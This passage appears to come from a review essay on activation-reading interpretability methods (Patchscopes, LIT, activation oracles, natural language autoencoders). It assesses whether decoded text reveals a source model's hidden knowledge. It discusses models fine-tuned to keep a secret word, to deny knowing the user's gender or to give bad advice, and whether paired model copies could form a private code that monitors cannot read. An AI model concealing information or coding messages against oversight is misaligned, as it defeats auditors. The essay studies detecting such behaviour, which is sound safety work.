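Li and colleagues next invented a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The source model learned about all 200, but the reading model learned about only 160 of them before its LIT training. The researchers tested the reading model on the other 40. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute directly from an activation and has no prior knowledge of the world.

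In a second experiment, only the reading model had learned the invented facts, and the source model was an ordinary Llama. Li and colleagues reason that the scores should have been zero if the text reflected the source model's knowledge.

| Attribute | Both learned: Patchscope | Both learned: LIT | Both learned: probe | Only reader learned: Patchscope | Only reader learned: LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
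| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The averages are slightly higher when the source model knows nothing, but this may not mean that its knowledge made no difference, because the two experiments also differ in what the reading model had learned. It had not learned about the people in the first experiment, but it had learned the names used in the second, according to the description that accompanies the results. Some of its correct answers in the second experiment could therefore come from its own memory, which would hide any help that the source model gave in the first.

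The scores are also not far above what guessing could produce. With ten equally common values, a random guess is right 10% of the time. If some values are more common, always naming the most common one does better. LIT's averages of 0.24 and 0.27 are above 0.10, but a reading model that had learned only which countries and dishes exist in this invented world, and which are most common, might achieve much of that improvement. The Patchscope has an even easier task because it gets a new attempt at every target layer.

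Memory can't fully explain the second experiment either. Before its LIT training, the reading model could recall about 69% of the attributes of the people it had been trained on, averaged over the six. If it had recovered each name from the activation and then retrieved the answer from its own weights, it should have scored much closer to 69% than to 27%. The activations may have conveyed the unfamiliar names badly, or the LIT training may have damaged its recall of the facts.

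The country row is not useful evidence, because even the source model got only 20% of the countries right when asked about them directly, and the reading model got 14%.

Li and colleagues conclude that a reading model may need to be trained on the same data as the source model. I would make a narrower claim, but the first experiment can't support even that on its own, because neither model's training gave the reading model any facts about the 40 people in the test. The training did give it the vocabulary. The probe's result of 0.25 doesn't settle the matter, because it could mean that the activations contain a faint trace of the facts, or that the probe also learned which answers are common. The probe was trained on only 160 people, with 4,096 numbers per activation.

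A more systematic test varied which models had learned the shuffled facts, using a prompt like the one in the Diana example. When the reading model had not learned the facts, it got 1% to 3% right over the first ten layers, whether or not the source model had learned them. When both models had learned them, the score rose to between 19% and 35%. The reading model's knowledge was clearly necessary here. The results table doesn't include a pairing in which only the reading model had learned the facts, which would be needed to test whether that knowledge was sufficient.

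In one experiment, a little of the source model's knowledge did appear in the decoded text. The source model was given a description of someone's attributes that ended with "Their name is", and the reading model had to produce the name. Both models had learned the names but connected them with different attributes, because the source model was trained on the shuffled facts and the reading model on the plausible ones. At the last two layers tested, the reading model produced part of the right name 14% of the time, but never the full name. Li and colleagues suggest that the source model was already about to output the first name, and a reading model with similar weights just completed the step. A logit lens would have shown the same thing. Even so, the connection between those attributes and that name came from the source model.

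### Secret words

Karvonen and colleagues found much clearer cases with their activation oracles. They used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo, a guessing game. Each copy gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never says it. The oracle had been trained only on the original Gemma's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave the copies the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

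The input text can't account for this result, because it is the same for every copy. A reader that saw only the prompt would be as likely to answer "gold" for one copy as for another, so if the 20 secrets are all different, its accuracy could average no more than 5%. The oracle could already produce the word "gold", but the information about which copy had that secret could come only from the activations.

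Another set of Gemma models had learned to assume that the user was male, or that the user was female, and to deny having this information. The oracle was right 97% of the time, and 99.5% when it received only the last ten activations, while guessing would give about 50%. A third test is less relevant because it hid an encoded instruction in the source model's prompt, so the oracle could have recovered the encoded text and worked out the instruction itself. It recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method.

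An oracle trained only on the LIT data found 4.4% of the taboo words when it received the activations of the whole prompt, but 21.6% when it received only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This should make us cautious about the zeros in PersonaQA, because a reading model can fail on one set of activations and succeed on another from the same run.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried subtracting the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned copy, so that what the two shared would largely cancel out. The copies had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An automated investigator that read the oracle's descriptions of these differences could usually identify the general subject of the fine-tuning. But it could also question both models, so its success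 doesn't show how informative the decoded text is by itself.

### A second biographical test

The original PersonaQA data were not public, so Karvonen and colleagues made their own version, with 100 people and only shuffled attributes. Every answer is therefore an ordinary word that the oracle already knows, such as "pizza" or "cricket". The test measures whether the oracle can connect a known word to the right person, but not whether it could report a word it had never seen, as Li and colleagues' version with invented attributes requires.

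The oracle also had more varied training than Li and colleagues' reader, which was trained only on the LIT data. The oracle's activations came from halfway through the source model, while Li and colleagues averaged their results over the first 15 layers. The source models were different too. Any of these differences could explain a better result.

The open models' oracles got about 14% of the answers right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right, but Anthropic's researchers had trained it somewhat differently, and the result hardly depended on which training data they used.

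The 14% score should be compared with what guessing would score. Often only three to five people in the set share a particular attribute, so giving everyone the same answer would usually score 3% to 5%, though it might score more for favourite sport. Training also teaches an oracle to answer in the right form, which alone could turn some failures into lucky guesses. A good control would be to ask the same questions about activations from the original model, which was never trained on the biographies.

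The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. The source models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the activations don't represent the facts very robustly. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the source models did.

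### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

One reply to these results is that the secrets were unusually easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They decoded these averages with a Patchscope and a logit lens, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its writing changed.

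The averages contained many clues about the fine-tuning. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, and the ten most likely tokens from its Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An automated investigator with access to such results did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Six of the models had been trained for the taboo game.

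Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If all the training examples share a feature, the model can learn to shift its activations toward it on every input. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, although in some cases the model learned the intended material less well. Karvonen and colleagues knew of the problem, and general chat made up 90% of the training data for the taboo and gender models they tested. This should have weakened the traces but may not have removed them.

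Even if this objection is right, the secrets still come from the source model. A constant shift toward "gold" is a fact about that copy of Gemma, and the oracle's text reported it. But the objection does limit how far the result generalises. A secret word or the user's gender is a single item that could be present in nearly every activation. There is little reason to expect the same of one fact among the millions a model learns in ordinary training.

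This criticism applies less to the biographical test. An oracle could infer from a constant shift that the source model was trained on text about food and board games, but it could not infer that Maria Silva likes pizza unless the activation varied with the name. The 14% on this test may therefore be better evidence about ordinary knowledge than the 21% on taboo words, even though it is much closer to what guessing might give.

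### Text inversion in newer oracles

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and they tried to design training data that avoids this problem. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers at once, this raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

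One of those tests gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers those tokens would fail, but one could pass by recovering the earlier context, which is also part of the input. The test can therefore show that the activations matter, but not that the source model added anything beyond the input.

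Supplying more activations has a similar drawback, since the inversion experiments showed that it makes the input far easier to rebuild. But it also gives the oracle more of the source model's processing to work with. Bauer and colleagues found that it reduced false details, and that an oracle with the last 50 activations could explain why a model was about to change its mind better than the same model could from the full text. The oracle did much worse with only the final activation.

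Bauer and colleagues also trained a control model on the same task, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. In one early run it did about as well as the oracle, though they report this in a footnote and say they are too unsure of it to offer it as strong evidence. Li and colleagues got the same result with their input-only baseline, and the same qualification applies, because a copy of the source model can compute the activations itself from the text. A copy of the original Gemma cannot get a secret this way if the secret exists only in a fine-tuned model, so text inversion does not undermine the taboo result.

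Repeated sampling also seems to support that result. In Bauer and colleagues' version of the taboo test, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. On a set of narrower tasks, however, their specially trained oracles matched simple linear probes and never clearly beat them.

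### What is left of the strong claim

The decoded text can report the source model's knowledge as well as the reading model's. An oracle that names a secret word is using information from the source model, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's own training could have identified the word.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that the reading model tends to give a plausible answer when it can form one from the input, even if the source model has learned something else. The oracles mostly succeeded where the input suggested no such answer. Nothing in the taboo prompt suggests one word over another, whereas the name Mohammad Aziz strongly suggests a country. The biographical test is a partial exception, since the names there could also mislead the reading model, though its scores were low.

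The reading model may still have to supply the words. The oracles recovered only secrets they could already name, and no reader in these experiments reported an invented country or sport that was absent from its training data. Without better evidence that the activations contained those facts, we can't tell whether the readers failed to decode them or the facts weren't there.

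## Whether a description that reconstructs an activation is true of it

Researchers rarely know what an activation contains unless they have planted a secret or a biography, so they usually have no correct answer to compare a reader's description with. Natural language autoencoders use the activation itself as the answer, testing how well a reconstructor can rebuild it from the description. But a description that lets the reconstructor do this isn't necessarily true.

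### The training objective and the evidence for it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the vector the reconstructor produces from the description alone. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. Their readers for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

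The formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both components on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the point where a text breaks off. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from its starting style. A third model has therefore influenced the descriptions before reconstruction training begins.

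Anthropic's main claim for the method is that the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. This held for all three Claude models on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 reader's rise from 83% to 86% on one test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five, so these scores don't show that the descriptions contain privileged information.

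The case studies are stronger evidence because the researchers checked the descriptions by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another case, they edited a description of an activation at the end of a line of verse, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting the related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

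The same descriptions contain many false claims about the input. For the Opus 4.6 reader, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. This is the most direct evidence that the objective favours true claims, but the effect was too noisy to be much use for checking a single claim. It also didn't lower the rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training.

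### How a false claim can earn the same reward

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the true activation, $(0.8, 0.6)$, comes from a text about a princess's charity work. One description reads "The text is about a British royal. It describes her charity work." Another reads "The text is about a British royal. It describes her coronation." The first sentence of each description is true, but the sentence about her coronation is false.

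If the reconstructor relies on the words "British royal" and produces $(0.6, 0.8)$ from both descriptions, each has a squared error of $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The verbalizer's reward is the negative of this error, so both descriptions get the same reward. The false description could even get a higher one. If this activation mostly represents royalty, the word "coronation" might move the reconstruction to about $(0.70, 0.71)$ and cut the error to roughly 0.02. A false claim lowers the reward only if it moves the reconstruction away from the activation.

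Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is worst for claims about what an activation does. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be right, wrong or missing without affecting the reconstruction score. They also reinterpret the deletion experiment, in which false claims related to the text mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims. We would expect this result if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and true claims are the closest on average.

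A better reconstructor wouldn't entirely solve this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove that even the best possible one leaves some information unrewarded. Many activations $H$ may fit the same description, and the reconstructor has to give one answer $u$ for all of them. When both vectors have length 1, $\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2H^\top u$. The lowest average error is therefore

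$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the activations that fit description $z$. If the possible activations point north, south, east and west with equal probability, their mean is zero. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose mean is also zero, so it earns no more than an empty description.

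### Flipping single claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how often the reconstructor ignores a claim, using a reader that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The unedited descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the match with an unrelated activation and 1 is a perfect match.

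Only 4.2% of the flips lowered the score by more than 0.02, and only 2.1% by more than 0.05. The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words. He concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input and very little of the detail.

Dingeto treats the 2% figure as a lower bound on the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how many claims were true, since a true claim can be irrelevant to the reconstruction.

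Dingeto also argues that most of the details were missing from the activation. A linear probe recovered them with a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6%, compared with 18% for the gist. If so, the verbalizer had little information about the details to decode and generated plausible ones instead. But linear probes can miss information, and Dingeto reports that such details do appear in Qwen's next-token predictions.

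### Choosing the true description from a line-up

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions from a released Qwen2.5-7B reader. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the reader's description with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor converted each description into a vector, and the original won a comparison if its vector was closer to the true activation than the alternative's.

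The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model make one, two or four of the original's claims false while keeping the style and nearly all the words. The original won 56% to 64% of comparisons against these altered versions, where guessing would give 50%. With one false claim, it won 60.2% (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with chance.

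In one conversation, the rival description differed by a single word, "copyright" instead of "trademark". Changes like this increased the reconstructor's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, from a baseline of 22 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, so on average rewording a description affected the error more than introducing a false claim did.

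The line-up result is hard to interpret because the test assumes that the reader's own description is true, as Denamganaï acknowledges. Lek and colleagues estimate that 92.6% of the claims made by Anthropic's released reader for the same Qwen model have no support in the source text. If "trademark" had been false, changing it to "copyright" would have replaced one false claim with another, and neither version should have won. Many such pairs would pull the result toward 0.5 even if the reconstructor were sensitive to truth. A fairer test would first check each claim against the conversation and alter only the true ones.

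The descriptions' advantage over those from other conversations doesn't depend on this assumption. They clearly contain enough to identify which activation they came from. But Denamganaï tested only claims about the conversation's content, not about the model's plans or intentions, which are what people most want such tools to reveal.

### Invented details during training

Lek and colleagues trained new readers with the standard method for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B. They had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, check each claim in the readers' descriptions against the source text. As reconstruction improved, invented details increased in all three. The descriptions also became more useful, increasingly helping DeepSeek tell apart similar texts that called for different answers to a question, such as who had lent a book to whom.

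This differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude, but it agrees with a separate study of Qwen2.5-7B. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that the share of claims true of the text fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The studies used different judges and texts, so the percentages aren't comparable, and larger models may behave differently.

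To reduce the problem, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA, which models the whole range of activations that fit a description. They add random noise to the activation and train the reconstructor to remove it using the description. The verbalizer receives a reward if its description makes the noise easier to remove, averaged over many noise levels. In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation points east and the noise has pushed it toward north. A description that rules out north now helps the reconstructor recover east, so it earns a reward that the standard method would not give.

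The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its starting level in all three models with Flow-NLA, but rose by up to 11 percentage points with the standard method. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. The last two columns show how often DeepSeek could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone.

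| Source model | Unsupported: Anthropic's reader | Unsupported: standard method | Unsupported: Flow-NLA | Questions answered: standard method | Questions answered: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

So descriptions can become more informative without including more invention. But most claims were still unsupported under Flow-NLA, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the source text supports them either, so a false claim is still rewarded if it helps to remove the noise. Lek and colleagues also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective.

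### Where the false details come from

Zhang and Turner's main experiment comes close to isolating the reading model's contribution. They trained two readers for the same Qwen model with the same method and changed only the summaries used at the start. Claude wrote its usual guesses for the first reader and false claims related to the text for the second. The first reader ended with an FVE of 0.70 and the second with 0.68, although 99.3% of the second reader's claims were false.

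The source model was the same in both cases, so the readers' training must have caused the difference in their descriptions. Reconstruction training removed some useless material. When every starting summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. False claims that varied with the text were much more persistent.

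Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false descriptions reconstruct activations so well. Even when told to write nonsense, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may account for most of the reconstruction. A reader trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn to use.

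This shows that a reader's training can determine what it invents, but not that every false detail comes from the reader. One of Lek and colleagues' examples looks like a mixture of recovered and invented details. The source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone called Jonn Hart, while the Qwen reader's description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The reader had recovered that the text was about a real name, and perhaps a little of the spelling, but made up the rest. Li and colleagues found a similar reliance on plausible guesses in PersonaQA.

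Some apparent inventions may even be correct reports about the source model. For a text on Korean historical records, the Opus reader's description falsely stated that the text mentioned the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. But a model processing a text on Korean records might well associate it with the annals, and its activation could represent them. A judge that sees only the source text has to count anything the source model added as an invention, including the privileged information that researchers hope to find. To separate the two cases, researchers could give the same activations to readers built from different models. Details that changed with the reader would probably come from the reader, while details that persisted could come from the activation or from expectations that the readers share.

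Fine-tuned models offer another way to separate the contributions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders to describe how the activations of a taboo-game model differ from those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the taboo-game models. Training the reader further on such differences improved the results on models it had not been trained on. As with the activation oracles, the information about which word was secret must have come from the source model.

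Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own audit is less clear on this point. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The descriptions sometimes named the study, even for prompts unrelated to it. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, so it could have named the study from its own training rather than from the activation. Verbalizers at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered, since a verbalizer relying only on its training should have mentioned them there too. A verbalizer built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better control.

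### Conventions between the two copies

Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together as copies of one model, they could develop a private code. A phrase might then reliably lead the reconstructor to produce a certain kind of activation but mean something else, or nothing, to any other reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE by much. In Denamganaï's version of the test, an outside model rewrote the descriptions. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the one produced from another conversation's description, but one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, even though a judge found the meaning unchanged. The outside model was a Qwen, like the reader, so the two may phrase things similarly. Shuffling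 the words moved the reconstruction 15.2%, so word order matters more than the choice of words.

These tests make it unlikely that the exact wording carries a code, but they can't rule out a code carried by false claims. If "Kristopher Ellis" had come to stand for any entertainer with a stage name, a French translation would preserve the code because it would keep the name.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on template stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false claims. He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. In the parts of the stories where the codes occurred, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't just worse in general.

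Descriptions from readers for full-sized models can't be entirely in a private code, because DeepSeek can use them. Given only a description, it picked the correct continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time for each of the four released readers that Lek and colleagues tested. The gist of a description, which tends to be right, may often be enough for that choice, so the false details could still be a code that works only between copies of the same model. Dingeto's swap would test this on a released reader if the new reconstructor came from another model family and was trained on independently written descriptions. The rewording tests all kept the original reconstructor.

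## What happens when the same procedure is run on several models

The simplest check for model dependence is to run one procedure on several models and compare the results. In the experiments described here, each model reads its own activations, so no map between models is needed. But this means the source model and the reading model change together. If Llama's text is better than Falcon's, Llama's activations may contain more information, or Llama may be better at putting that information into words.

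### Next tokens and descriptions

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared four older models: LLaMA 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. At each layer, they took the activation at the last position of a text and tried to predict which token the model would output. They used their repetition prompt, the logit lens, and the tuned lens, which adds a fitted linear map before the logit lens. They scored each method by the share of texts for which its top token matched the model's.

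From about layer 10 upward, the repetition prompt did best in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10 every method did poorly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the others.

The pattern recurs in all four models, but the results are not independent confirmations. Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA, and LLaMA 2 is LLaMA's successor. GPT-J and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, a public text collection that also supplied the test texts. The agreement about layer 10 is also only approximate, because that layer is more than a third of the way through GPT-J's 28 layers but only a quarter of the way through LLaMA 2 13B's 40. Finally, the next token is the information most likely to be readable in any language model, since training fits the later layers to extract it.

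Descriptions of people and things were less uniform. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had Vicuna and Pythia models describe 200 very popular and 200 obscure subjects, and compared the text with Wikipedia's short descriptions. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model did better than the 12-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the larger model may be geared toward producing output at the expense of combining the input tokens, but they did not test this. The larger model might also be worse at following the prompt's pattern. Giving both models the names as ordinary text in the same prompt would show whether the difference has anything to do with activations.

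The two families also produced different descriptions of "Will Smith" before reaching the actor. Vicuna 13B described the Smithsonian museum at layer 1, a rock band at layer 2 and the actor at layer 3. Pythia 12B described the gun maker Smith & Wesson at layer 1 and the actor at layer 2. Both layer-1 activations may have encoded only "Smith", to which each model then added its most likely continuation, so the different descriptions don't necessarily show that the models represent the name differently at first.

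Another difference almost certainly comes from how the activations were decoded. From layer 7 onward, Vicuna's output stopped describing Paris Hilton and instead described the letter "x" as a placeholder for a variable, which is the placeholder contamination discussed earlier. The Pythia examples that Ghandeharioun and colleagues print still describe the right subject at layer 10, though they are a small selection and mostly concern other subjects. The researchers do not explain why some models might be more prone to contamination. Anyone comparing the two models at layer 8 could easily mistake it for evidence that Pythia's activations contained more about their subjects.

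### Facts decoded from whole claims

A name is a small thing to decode. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, tried to decode what a model knows about an entire sentence. They gave LLaMA 2 7B a claim such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", asked it to judge whether the claim was true, and saved the activations of every token at every layer. To get a single vector per layer, they added some of them together:

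$$s^\ell = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^\ell$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the last token of each noun and verb and 0 for all other tokens. Then $s^\ell$ replaced an "x" at the very start of a second run. The second prompt contained three worked examples, each a claim followed by a verdict and a list of facts, so the model continued with a verdict and facts of its own, such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25). A program turned each list into a graph, with things as nodes and relations as edges. The sequence of graphs shows how the decoded facts change from layer to layer.

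The main study used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection of general factual claims, and 400 from CLIMATE-FEVER, a similar collection on climate change. LLaMA 2 judged only 58% of the FEVER claims correctly, below the 73% it would have scored by answering "true" every time.

Over several hundred FEVER claims, the decoded text changed in stages across the layers. In layers 1 to 3, only 40% of the outputs were lists of facts, mostly about single words. At layer 4 the share rose to 75%. In layers 5 to 21, the text gave facts about the claim's subject and gradually moved closer to the claim itself. For a claim that Empress Matilda moved to Germany as a child, the text from layer 7 gave her birthplace and the text from layer 18 mentioned the move. From layer 27 on, over 90% of the outputs were not lists of facts, and many were nonsense or remarks about the Beatles, who appeared in the last worked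 example.

Bronzini and colleagues speculate that the last layers contain little factual knowledge, but the set-up suggests another explanation. Every vector enters the second run at the input, where the model normally receives the vector for a single word. An activation from layer 30 probably differs from such a vector much more than one from layer 5 does, so the model may have been unable to use it regardless of what it contained.

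The output also depended heavily on which tokens went into the sum, even with the same model, claim and activations. For the claim that Bojack Horseman's creator is American, the sum described above produced facts about the right television show from layer 6 to layer 21. Summing all the tokens instead produced facts about a different show, *Hannibal*, at layers 8, 9 and 11 to 13.

Repeating the procedure with no deliberate change can also alter the decoded text. Bronzini and colleagues print two sets of outputs for the Bojack claim, both from the same model and choice of tokens. At layer 8, the show's creator is Raphael Bob-Waksberg in one set and Ryan Murphy in the other. A difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the variation between repeated runs on one model.

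### One claim in four models

In an appendix, Bronzini and colleagues ran the procedure on LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and Falcon 7B with one claim, "Robin was murdered by the Joker in a 1989 book". They print the outputs without discussing them. The table adds their LLaMA 2 7B output for the same claim and gives the first and last layers that produced facts about Robin, the Joker or Batman in each model.

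| Model | Layers | First | Last | Last, as share of depth | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 3 | 19 | 59% | The Beatles, then requests for clarification |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 3 | 23 | 58% | "This statement is true", then offers of help |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 5 | 22 | 69% | Remarks that the user had supplied no claim |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 1 | 17 | 53% | Rafael Nadal, then New York |

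In all four models, the middle layers gave facts about the right fictional world, and the late layers gave text unrelated to the claim. The two LLaMA 2 models stopped giving related text at different layers, but at almost the same relative depth. The first few layers were less consistent across models. LLaMA 2 13B listed J. K. Rowling and Harry Potter, and LLaMA 3 listed novels by Stephen King. They may both have been responding to the word "book". Falcon's first few layers already gave text about the Joker and the actor Joaquin Phoenix.

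The models also differed in the middle layers. LLaMA 2 13B mostly repeated that the Joker is Batman's enemy. LLaMA 3 wrote longer lists, which included a comic called *The Killing Joke*. Falcon often wrote only that the Joker, Batman and Robin are people. At layers 4 and 8, it wrote about Jack the Ripper, who fits the theme of murder, and one of his victims.

The text decoded from both models got the murder wrong. For LLaMA 2 7B, it said at several layers that Batman killed the Joker, and for LLaMA 3 at layer 10, it listed Robin among the people the Joker did not kill. These errors don't necessarily mean that either model represents the murder incorrectly. A sum of vectors doesn't record word order, so it can preserve who killed whom only if attention has already written that information into the activations of the individual words.

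Falcon's late layers show why a well-formed output is a poor measure of success. At about ten of them, Falcon produced a correctly formatted list saying that New York is a city in the USA and the country's capital. The list has the same form as the prompt's first worked example, which is about Berlin. A score that counted valid lists would rate these layers above LLaMA 2 7B's late layers, which produced no lists, although neither set of outputs had anything to do with Robin.

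A result from one claim is weak evidence of how models differ. Within LLaMA 2 7B, the text broke down at layer 24 for the claim about Empress Matilda, at layer 22 for Bojack Horseman and at layer 20 for Robin. This four-layer spread between claims is nearly as large as the spread between the three 32-layer models for a single claim. Bronzini and colleagues warn that their findings may vary with a model's architecture and with the task, but neither a comparison between Falcon and LLaMA nor one between Llama and Qwen can isolate the effect of architecture.

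### Steering methods on 36 models

Much larger comparisons exist for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening in its computation. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These methods don't produce descriptions of activations, but they rely on some of the same assumptions as a Patchscope, because one builds on the logit lens and the other two build on activation patching.

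The logit-lens method, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability has grown between an earlier layer and the last one. Among the tokens that are reasonably likely to begin with, each gets the score

$$\log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

where $q_L(x)$ is token $x$'s probability at the last layer and $q_P(x)$ is its probability at the earlier one. A token that rises from 0.01 to 0.2 scores 3.0, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.4 scores only 0.29 and loses, even though the model considers it twice as likely.

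The DoLa paper reported results only for the first LLaMA family. Da Silva and colleagues tried the method on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With the best settings found for each model, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for LLaMA 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It didn't change for five others and fell for three, including Qwen 2 72B, which dropped from 44% to 39%. On a second test, which asks for the correct continuation of a news text, LLaMA improved again but Pythia got worse.

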